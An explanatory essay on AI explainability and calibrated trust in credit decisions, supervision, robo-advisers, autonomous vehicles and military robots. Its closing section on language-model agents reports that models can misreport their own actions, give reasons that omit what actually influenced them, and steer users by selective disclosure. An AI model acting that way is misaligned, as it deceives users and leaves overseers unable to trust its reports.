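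A loan officer will learn less from experience than a doctor does, because a lender finds out whether applicants repay only by lending to them. If the officer refuses 100 applicants and 80 of them would have repaid, her records will not show the mistake. She can discover that the lending rule is too generous but not that it is too strict. A lender could test whether the rule is too strict by approving a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off. If 20 of 100 such borrowers defaulted and each default cost €3,000, the test would cost €60,000, less the interest that the others paid.

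The validator needs those results to check the weights. Even a faithful explanation of one refusal cannot establish whether missed payments predict default as strongly as the rule assumes. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors. It makes a similar distinction between local explanations, which cover one output and matter more to customers, and global explanations, which describe a model's general behaviour and matter more to developers, validators and regulators.

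A supervisor must also consider what happens if the rule is wrong about many borrowers at once. A weight that worked when jobs were plentiful may fail in a recession and leave the bank with too little capital. A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025) reports that in August 2025 an arm of the Bank for International Settlements joined the Hong Kong and British regulators to build prototype explanation tools for this kind of supervision.

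### Reasons for a refusal in Europe

European law gives applicants a right to an explanation they can use. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified that right in February 2025 in a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator had refused a customer in Austria because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good.

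The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide this information, and another court needed to know what the company must do to comply. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment in case C-203/22, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how.

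The court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, although the court did not require one in every case. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. For the invented lender, a suitable letter would name the three inputs, explain how each affects the score, and add that debts of €10,000 would have led to approval.

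The words "actually applied" would also rule out post-hoc explanations that are merely plausible, although the ruling sets no technical test of faithfulness. If a credit agency explains a neural network with a simpler model that reaches similar scores by different means, as Rudin suspected in the case of COMPAS, the customer receives an account of a procedure the agency did not apply.

Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that objects must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically exclude the customer's right of access when a trade secret is at stake.

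In 2023 the CJEU held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives it relies heavily on it. An agency therefore can't avoid the duty just by leaving the final refusal to a lender.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles correspond to different people in the loan example:

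- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of over-reliance, and override its output.
- Article 86 lets a person whom a decision seriously affects ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

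Article 86 could help an applicant even when a loan officer signs the refusal, because it does not require a fully automated decision. But if the lender's staff chose the weights themselves, the invented rule may not count as AI and so may fall outside the Act. The GDPR can still apply.

Lenders also have more time to comply than the original Act allowed. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a section on remedies, outside the chapter on high-risk systems, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so applicants may have difficulty using it before December 2027.

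### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for denying credit long before the current interest in explainable AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that denies credit to a consumer must send an adverse-action notice. In the notice, the lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

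The official commentary on Regulation B has long let lenders choose how to pick those reasons from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. The two methods can produce completely different reasons. Suppose people who just pass the invented rule have, on average, an income of €40,000, debts of €10,000 and one missed payment, giving them a score of 60.

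| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | 0 |
| Debt | −5 | −5 |
| Missed payments | −15 | 0 |

One notice would list income as the main reason and the other would list only debt, though both describe the rule accurately. The comparison with people who just passed is more useful for deciding what to change, because it starts from the cut-off. But it would hide the missed payment from an applicant who could have disputed it. The commentary also does not require the lender to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can be lawful without stating how far she was from approval.

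The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in 2026. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* does not list adverse-action notices among the amended provisions. Applicants have, however, lost a ground for complaint. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule removed the "effects test" for disparate impact, effective 21 July 2026.

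Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. NCLC, a consumer-law centre, criticises the CFPB for asserting that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Suppose a lending rule refuses far more women than men because of how it counts income, although both groups repay equally well. An accurate notice would give low income as the reason for each woman's refusal, but it would not reveal the pattern. Under the amended regulation, the pattern alone would not make the lender liable.

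### Supervisors and complex models

A lender that can write a lawful notice may still have trouble satisfying its supervisor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States on model risk, which is the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. Few of the documents mentioned explainability, but it was implicit in most of them. Under this guidance, directors should understand the models well enough to challenge them, developers should document the theory and assumptions, and validators should check that the design is sound.

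A one-page document could meet these demands for the invented rule. A deep neural network has thousands of interacting parameters and no stated theory of credit for a validator to assess. Under bank capital rules, a model's projections should also be "plausible and intuitive". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch regulators, who point out that an AI estimate may be unintuitive but more accurate.

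Under the guidelines, a complex model used for important decisions receives a high risk rating and closer scrutiny. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it. Closer scrutiny makes sense because an unexplained error in a major lending model does more harm than one in a model that sorts office mail. But it also makes the rules hardest to follow where banks might gain the most from complex models.

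Post-hoc methods resolve only part of the conflict. It is hard to check whether their explanations are faithful to the model, and small changes in the data can alter those explanations drastically, so two almost identical applicants could receive different reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that banks may need several methods for different audiences. A validator could treat disagreement between the methods as a sign of a problem, but could not tell from it which explanation was right.

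Models bought from vendors make this harder. In a 2024 British survey, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models. The Emirati central bank's standards treat a vendor's model as unfit for use if the bank using it does not fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts validation of vendor models based on the best information available.

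Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose limited waivers that would let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight and install circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. They also want developers to show how much the complex model improves on simpler ones across varied scenarios. The variety matters because a model could far outperform simpler ones on loans from prosperous years but fail when unemployment rises.

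They are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, and suggest allowing AI only for certain exposures or applying a stricter output floor. The floor prevents a bank's own model from reducing its measured risk below a set percentage of the result from a standard method. Under Basel III, the current international capital rules, that percentage is 72.5%. If the standard method gives a bank €100 million of risk-weighted assets and its own model gives €50 million, the bank must use €72.5 million. At a capital requirement of 8%, it must then hold €5.8 million of capital, compared with €7.2 million if the floor were 90%. The floor protects the bank's creditors by limiting the damage from a mistake that nobody understands, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses.

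The American documents in that review are out of date because three banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for "effective challenge" by objective experts. It also says that for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than assessing the theory behind them. This comes close to the compromise that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend, but the safeguards are weaker because the guidance sets no enforceable standards and failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices.

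The guidance in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. The bulletin also withdraws 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announces a request for information about banks' use of AI. In June 2026, The Financial Express reported that the request was still planned and that regulators were scrutinizing AI more closely.

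The new definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The invented rule might therefore fall outside the guidance, even if a lender used it to decide thousands of loans a day. The lender would still have to send notices to the people it refused.

### A robo-adviser with a mathematical proof

Customers usually see none of this checking. A lender or investment firm could tell them about it, and Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether that would change their trust or behaviour. A robo-adviser is software that invests a customer's money. Formal verification proves mathematically that software has a stated property for every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample of inputs. The property might be

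for every customer x: if x is risk-averse, then f(x) is a low-risk portfolio

where f is the adviser's method of choosing a portfolio. A solver searches for a customer who breaks the rule. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for everyone.

In the experiment, 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to let an adviser invest. Each person was randomly assigned a robo-adviser with no quality information, a robo-adviser certified by the testing organisation TÜV, a formally verified robo-adviser, or a certified human adviser.

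| Average before participants learned the result | No information | Certified | Verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Perceived understanding of the adviser, from 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment (p = 0.54) differed significantly between the three robo-advisers. Tausch and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the higher median investment for the verified one and suggest that the proof may have influenced behaviour unconsciously. The median is weak evidence for this because many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could move it a long way. The means differ by about €4,300, but the sums varied so widely that the true difference could plausibly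 be anywhere from €3,000 less to €12,000 more.

People who read about the proof reported a better understanding of the adviser than people who received no information, but nobody tested whether they actually understood it better. They read that mathematicians' methods had confirmed the software's results, but not how the software chose investments. Their response may therefore resemble the false sense of understanding that empty explanations gave users of Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app.

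Participants then learned that the adviser had either gained 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, although participants were told that market conditions had contributed. The proof was about whether the adviser respected customers' preferences, and a sound adviser can do that and still lose money in a falling market. Participants may therefore have given one result too much weight, but they had little reason to expect a proof about preferences to improve their returns.

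Participants invested imaginary money, so the amounts measure their intentions better than their reliance on the adviser. The descriptions also included disclaimers, and people with the certified adviser read that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, which may have cancelled out the reassurance. Stated trust still accounted for 24% of the variation in the amounts invested.

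### Whether auditors can support applicants' trust

An applicant can't run a solver or inspect a lender's files. If auditors do both for her, she could have extrinsic trust in the lender's model, based on the auditors' findings rather than the model's reasoning. Auditors can also detect faults that she couldn't find from her own refusal, such as a model that treats men and women differently when they repay equally well.

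The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets already relies on an authority or court, rather than the applicant, to examine the secret and decide how much of it she may see. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as proceedings in camera, or behind closed doors. The authority or court does not certify that the model is accurate or fair, so the applicant would be mistaken to take its involvement as a sign of quality.

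Auditors must also check what matters to applicants. Suppose a lender raises its cut-off score for approving loans from 60 to 80. Fewer borrowers default, so a validator protecting the lender may approve of the change, but the lender also refuses more people who would have repaid. A favourable report on the lender's losses would be true, but it would not give applicants reason to trust that the lender will treat them fairly.

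The auditor's independence matters too, because a lender can pay for a flattering review. The American guidance of 2011 discussed in detail reviewers' separate reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance puts less emphasis on independence and states that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on organisational structure. A rigorous reviewer inside the bank may well find more faults than an outsider. But an applicant can't observe how rigorous a review was, though she could at least learn whether the reviewer worked for the bank.

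A sound audit helps an applicant's trust only if she hears about it and interprets it correctly. Tausch and colleagues review mixed evidence on labels. Some studies of seals on shopping websites found more trust, while a recent study of AI certification labels found no effect. One possible reason is that a label helps only when people's trust starts out low. In a 1999 study, a seal that vouched for a website's business and security practices led shoppers to expect better products. An "audited" label on a lender could lead applicants to expect fair decisions even if the auditor checked only data security. The cost of an audit makes it harder to fake but does not prevent this misunderstanding.

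Supervisors also usually keep their findings about individual banks confidential. An applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether the model passed or the bank is repairing it. Her trust would be the same in both cases, so the audit would not make it warranted. To change that, someone would have to publish what the auditor tested, who paid for the audit, when the result expires and whether the model failed. The lender could still keep its formula secret.

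An audit can still protect applicants who have never heard of it, by forcing the lender to fix or withdraw a bad model. It protects them less well from errors in their own records. Suppose a lender receives 50,000 applications a year, and 1% of them wrongly record a missed payment. An auditor who checks 200 files at random should expect to find two of the 500 errors. An applicant can recognise the error in her own file immediately if the refusal mentions the missed payment, but she also needs someone at the lender with the authority to correct it and reconsider the loan.

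## Autonomous systems: operators, drivers and passengers

A driver has much less time to study an explanation than a loan applicant, who can take a week to study a refusal. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, so it travels about 140 metres while the driver spends five seconds reading, and it keeps acting during that time. An autonomous vehicle brakes or changes lanes unless somebody stops it, whereas the output of X-ray software has no effect until a doctor acts on it. A person therefore usually relies on the vehicle simply by not intervening.

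How a person can act on an explanation from an autonomous vehicle depends on their role. An operator may supervise several vehicles remotely and approve their plans. The driver of a partly automated car must be ready to take the wheel. A passenger in a driverless car may have no controls, so an explanation can reassure or worry them during the ride, but they can act on it only by asking the car to stop or by not using it again.

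### Situation awareness and how researchers measure it

Operators and drivers need to know what is happening around them as well as how good the machine is. Researchers call this situation awareness, and many use a theory that Endsley, a specialist in how people work with machines, published in 1995. It has three levels:

- perception, or noticing what matters (a driver sees a ball roll into the road);
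- comprehension, or understanding what it means (a child may be chasing the ball);
- projection, or anticipating what will happen next (the child may run out in front of the car).

The standard measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Researchers pause a simulation, blank the screen and ask factual questions about the situation. They might ask a driver which lane the lorry was in, why the car was slowing down and where it would have been ten seconds later. They then score the answers against the simulator's record.

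Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, used this technique with 48 people who watched a person and a software-controlled teammate work in the video game Minecraft. They paused each ten-minute episode every two minutes and asked multiple-choice questions about each level of awareness. Participants saw either a short phrase about the teammate's behaviour, the decision tree that controlled it, or no explanation. Explanations improved the higher levels of awareness but not perception, probably because participants could already see the teammate's screen.

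Paleja and colleagues then had people build a house alongside the teammate. Novices did better with explanations, although the more detailed ones could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations, because they already knew roughly what to do and reading about the teammate distracted them more than it helped.

Pausing a task to measure people's awareness can distract them and add stress, so Paleja and colleagues measured awareness and performance in separate experiments. Blanking a driver's view on a real road would also be unsafe. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) cites studies in which people's eye movements correlated strongly with standard measures of awareness. A car could record eye movements without interrupting the driver, but a driver may look straight at a cyclist without working out where the cyclist is going.

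### One display at three levels

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed what a display about an agent should contain to support each level of awareness. Agents here are robots or software that pursue goals with some independence. Level 1 of the model covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, how likely they are and what remains uncertain.

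Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 80 km/h, with a driver ready to take over, and a lorry has stopped in the lane ahead.

| Level | What the display shows | What the driver can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions and plans | "Moving to left lane" | Whether the car is about to do what she expects |
| 2. Reasoning | "Stopped lorry ahead, left lane clear" | Whether the car has missed something, such as a motorcycle in that lane |
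| 3. Projected outcome | "Past the lorry in 9 seconds. Spray may be hiding traffic behind" | Whether to take over before the car changes lanes |

In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues do not require all three levels of information, and suggest that an operator short of time may need only the plan and the projected outcome. If leaving out the reasoning saves the driver two seconds of reading, the car travels 44 metres less before she decides. But without the reasoning, she would not learn that the car had not detected the motorcycle.

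The levels describe what the display shows, which may differ from what the driver is aware of. She may not read the second line, or that line may not give the actual reason the car changed lanes.

Like Lee and See, Chen and colleagues wanted trust to be calibrated, and they did not expect it to rise with transparency. They also describe an outcome in which the operator overrides a machine that is wrong, but makes a wrong correction herself. This matters more for vehicles than for yes-or-no diagnoses. A driver might rightly stop the car from changing lanes and then brake so hard that the van behind hits her. Appropriate reliance on a vehicle therefore takes driving skill as well as judgement, and drivers may lose that skill if the car does most of the driving.

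### Information about the person

Lyons had proposed a broader set of models in 2013, which Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes in detail. Four of them concern what a robot should convey to a person:

- the intentional model covers what the designers built the robot for and how it pursues that purpose;
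- the task model covers its current goal, its progress, its abilities and the errors it tends to make;
- the analytical model covers how it reaches decisions;
- the environmental model covers what it senses around it.

The analytical model can help an operator decide when to step in. If she knows that a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors, she can take over when she hears that someone has tampered with the sensors.

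Lyons's other two models concern what the robot conveys about the person. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task. The human state model covers whether the person is tired, distressed or overloaded, so that the robot can alert them, recommend more automation or take control. Drivers would benefit from seeing this information because a car's assessment of them can be wrong. If the car detects sunglasses as closed eyes and does not return control, the driver needs to know why before they can correct the error.

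Some of the researchers behind the three-level model later added communication from the person to the agent. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency and Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) proposed that the person and the agent should each share their goals, reasoning and projections. Suppose an agent plans a route around three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer applies. If the display lists the constraints, she can tell the agent to ignore that one, and it can find a better route.

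The later model also describes how a change at one level affects the others. If a vehicle on its way to a tree meets an obstruction, its predicted outcome changes, which may lead it to choose a different goal. A display that updates the plan but not the reasons would leave the operator reading an old justification for a new action. The experiments that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review mostly tested communication from the agent to the person and left two-way communication for later.

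### Experiments with military robots

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the three levels with a simulated robot that travels with soldiers. They randomly assigned 15 students to each of three displays. The first showed the condition of the robot's battery, communications, sensors and mechanical parts. The second added zones of possible shelling, radio jamming and rough ground, which explained changes in the robot's condition. The third also showed the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route and which zones were uncertain. The students watched six scenarios and answered questions about what was happening.

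| | Status | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before (sum of 11 ratings from 1 to 7) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Score on four questions that every display could answer | 78.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

Boyce and colleagues predicted that more transparency would raise trust, although Boyce and Chen had both signed the 2014 report that warned against expecting this. Trust rose only in the group that saw status and reasons. The change in trust differed significantly across the groups (p = 0.045), but no comparison between individual groups was significant, and a different trust questionnaire showed no such pattern (p = 0.68).

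The results for awareness are even weaker. A combined test of the four shared questions found a difference between the groups (p = 0.014), but follow-up comparisons did not identify which groups differed, and the average scores were almost the same. When Boyce and colleagues asked why the robot had lost resources, scores averaged 31% with the basic display, 86% with reasons and 79% with both reasons and projections, but the basic display did not contain the answer. The students had no decisions to make about the robot, so the experiment could not test whether they relied on it appropriately.

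In a 2016 study of the same kind of robot, Selkowitz and colleagues tested the effects of projections and uncertainty information separately by having each participant use four displays. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future better when the display included projections. They also trusted the robot more than when they saw only its status, or only its status and reasons. Adding uncertainty information did not improve awareness or trust. Trust fell slightly, but not significantly.

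Also in 2016, Mercado and colleagues tested the decisions of participants who directed unmanned vehicles and chose between two plans, the first of which the agent recommended. Bhaskara reports how often participants accepted correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones. The figures for the plan-only display can be calculated from the increases she gives.

| What the agent displayed | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
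|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Participants became better at both tasks, whereas the doctors in the invented example accepted more recommendations, right or wrong, when given a persuasive explanation. If half the recommendations were right, participants would have decided correctly in about 66% of cases with the plan alone and 85% with the fullest display. Information about uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad plans. A statement such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" gives an operator a specific reason to doubt a plan, and participants could compare it with intelligence messages received during the task.

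In Mercado's study, trust in the agent's recommendations was higher with the fullest display than with the plan alone. This seems to conflict with Selkowitz and colleagues' result, but the two studies may agree. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe Mercado's fullest display as adding projections and uncertainty together, so the projections could explain the higher trust.

### When one more detail makes decisions worse

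Wright and colleagues asked participants to guide a convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader. It recommended route changes without giving a reason, with a reason such as dense fog, or with both the reason and how long ago the report had arrived.

When participants had little other information about the new route, giving a reason led them to accept fewer wrong recommendations. Adding the time of the report cancelled this benefit. "Dense fog, 1 hour" is hard to interpret because participants couldn't tell whether the fog had since lifted or thickened. Those who saw only the reason reported the least trust, significantly less than those who also saw the time, so a designer aiming for high trust would have chosen a worse display.

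In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasons then helped little, and people who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse when given reasons. An operator who can already compare the routes has less to learn from the agent's explanation.

Bhaskara's review covers five studies, including these from 2016. Displaying the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more information did not reliably improve it further and sometimes made it worse. Workload did not change in the three studies that measured it, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to rise with the amount of information. Results for trust and ease of use were inconsistent. The studies used similar labels for displays that contained different information, so a designer cannot conclude that "high transparency" has any single effect.

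Only Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness, and none of the five studies tested whether operators accurately understood how the agent worked. Better decisions could therefore have come from something other than better understanding. Chen co-wrote at least three of the five studies, so much of the support for the model came from people who had developed it.

### Control rooms and ships

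Experiments with professionals suggest that the type of automation matters. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In two of them, displays showed what the automation was doing in individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks, which block an action until a condition is met. Crews performed better when they could see this activity.

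In the third study, automation carried out whole operating procedures and dedicated displays showed the crews what it was doing, but the benefit did not appear. One possible reason is that an operator can see at a glance that an interlock is blocking a pump, but has to follow a procedure over time to know whether the next step is right. The separate displays may also have drawn attention away from the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to automation that acts like an agent, the kind Chen and colleagues' model is meant for.

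Results from shipping are more favourable. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret displays from a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and shallow water. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four levels of transparency. More transparency improved their awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic generally made the task harder, but with enough transparency the navigators understood the system's reasoning as well in complex situations as in simple ones.

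However, the operators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. How much this delay matters depends on the vehicle. In ten extra seconds, a ship at 15 knots travels about 77 metres, which is usually acceptable on open water, while a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn developers to take care when applying the results to time-critical tasks. Researchers also have to time the operators, because a workload questionnaire would not detect the delay.

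### When a car misdescribes what it is doing

Passengers know less about machines than navigators do, but most can recognise a false statement about the road in front of them. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, used this ability to study the effect of wrong explanations. They showed 232 people short videos from inside a simulated autonomous car, with explanations on the dashboard and in a synthetic voice. Each participant watched nine scenes in three versions that differed only in the explanation. The car drove correctly and lawfully in all of them.

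In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. The accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave the wrong reason by replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist. A third gave both the wrong action and the wrong reason, that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car, from 0 to 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
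| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, from 0 to 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability, from 0 to 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were highly significant. Even with accurate explanations, most people would rather have driven themselves. Wrong actions reduced confidence more if they would have caused an accident if the car had actually performed them. Participants were less willing to rely on the car in scenes they considered more dangerous, but once danger was taken into account, greater difficulty made them more willing. Perhaps they were happy to let the car handle a difficult manoeuvre if a mistake would not hurt anyone.

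The participants were about 24 on average and watched videos, so their answers reflect stated preferences rather than actual reliance. The experiment shows how much harm wrong explanations do compared with accurate ones, but not whether accurate explanations are better than none, because every version included one.

### Whether the loss of confidence is warranted

The fall in confidence in the car's driving ability may be reasonable, even though the driving never changed. A clip of under 30 seconds is weak evidence about how a car will drive next year, and the car's explanations could provide more evidence. If the car has really mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, it may stop safely this time but misjudge the pedestrian's speed next time.

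How much a wrong explanation should lower a passenger's trust in a car depends on how the explanation and the driving are connected. Suppose 5% of cars have a fault in recognising objects. Cars with the fault misdescribe 30% of scenes, and the others misdescribe 3% because of glitches in the software that writes the messages. After one wrong message, the probability that the car is faulty rises from 5% to about 34%, and a passenger would be right to lose confidence. If the message software instead works separately from object recognition and misdescribes 3% of scenes in every car, a wrong message is not evidence of the fault, and the probability stays at 5%.

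The researchers wrote the experiment's wrong explanations themselves, so the errors did not result from any weakness in the driving. The loss of confidence in the driving was unwarranted in that no difference in driving ability caused it, but it was still reasonable. A false description of the road gives passengers some reason to suspect the car's sensors, and they usually cannot check how its software is organised. The maker could help by saying whether the messages come from the system that drives the car.

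Lower comfort is easier to defend, at least for a driver who has to supervise the car, because she relies on its messages to decide when to take over. If the display announces a move to the right while the car is braking, she may check the wrong mirror as a van approaches from behind. She can rightly stop trusting the car's messages about its actions while still trusting its driving.

If false explanations make good driving look bad, people may also overrate bad driving when the explanations are accurate and fluent. Researchers could check this by using Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust and varying the driving as well as the explanations. They should measure safety as well as opinion. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study by Koo and colleagues in which people drove more safely when the car explained both what it was doing and why, but preferred to hear only why.

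### Software agents built on language models

Agents that act through email, calendars and other software raise many of the same problems as vehicles. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant, built on a language model, that organises its user's week. Chen and colleagues' levels apply directly to it. The assistant might report that it is moving a dental appointment and asking the user's manager to postpone a meeting (level 1), that it is doing so because the user usually puts family events first (level 2), and that the manager may refuse (level 3).

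Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that perception, comprehension and projection remain useful for agentic AI, but each becomes harder. Their argument is conceptual, not based on an experiment. They identify uncertainty about what the agent will do, whether its statements are well founded, and whether the agent itself will stay the same.

An agent may choose later steps based on the results of earlier ones, so the plan on the screen can change at any time. Early steps can also commit the user to later ones. Once the assistant has emailed the manager, the user cannot take the request back, even if she rejects the rest of the plan. A useful level 1 display would mark the steps that cannot be undone. It should also list completed actions from the software's own log, because a language model can misreport what it has done.

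At level 2, the agent's written reasons may leave out what influenced its choice, as tests with planted hints have found. A display can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Mirsky and colleagues point out that an assistant can steer a user by choosing which facts to disclose. For example, it might list three free evenings but omit the one the user would have preferred.

For level 3, Lou and colleagues propose measuring "projection congruence", the extent to which the person and the agent expect the same futures and give the same weight to competing goals. The user and the assistant may both expect the manager to be annoyed, but the assistant may treat this as a minor drawback while the user is hoping for a promotion. Predicting the manager's reaction correctly would not reveal this disagreement, so a practical use of two-way transparency would be for the display to also show how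 the assistant ranked the user's priorities and let her change them.

A model update, a new tool or stored memories of past conversations may also change how an agent behaves between tasks without the user noticing. The three levels describe an agent's current actions and projected next steps, so a user who relies on its past record also needs to be told what has changed since she began to trust it.

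Asking the user to approve every step is not a practical substitute for this information. If an assistant takes 200 steps a day and she spends 30 seconds on each, she will spend 100 minutes on approvals. If it asks only about the ten steps that cannot be undone, she will spend five minutes. Mirsky and colleagues warn that frequent requests burden people, and that handing a decision to someone without enough time, context or expertise is ineffective. They suggest letting users set limits in advance, as some planners of drone missions do. The user could allow the assistant to move routine appointments but not to cancel meetings, and the calendar software could enforce the rule however the assistant explains its actions.

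Researchers could test these displays with the freeze-and-ask technique, since pausing a software agent is usually safer than pausing a car. They could hide the screen and ask the user what the agent has done, why, and what it will do next. They could then check answers about past actions against the log, and check predictions by letting the agent continue. Answers about the agent's reasons would be harder to check, because the agent's explanation may be wrong.
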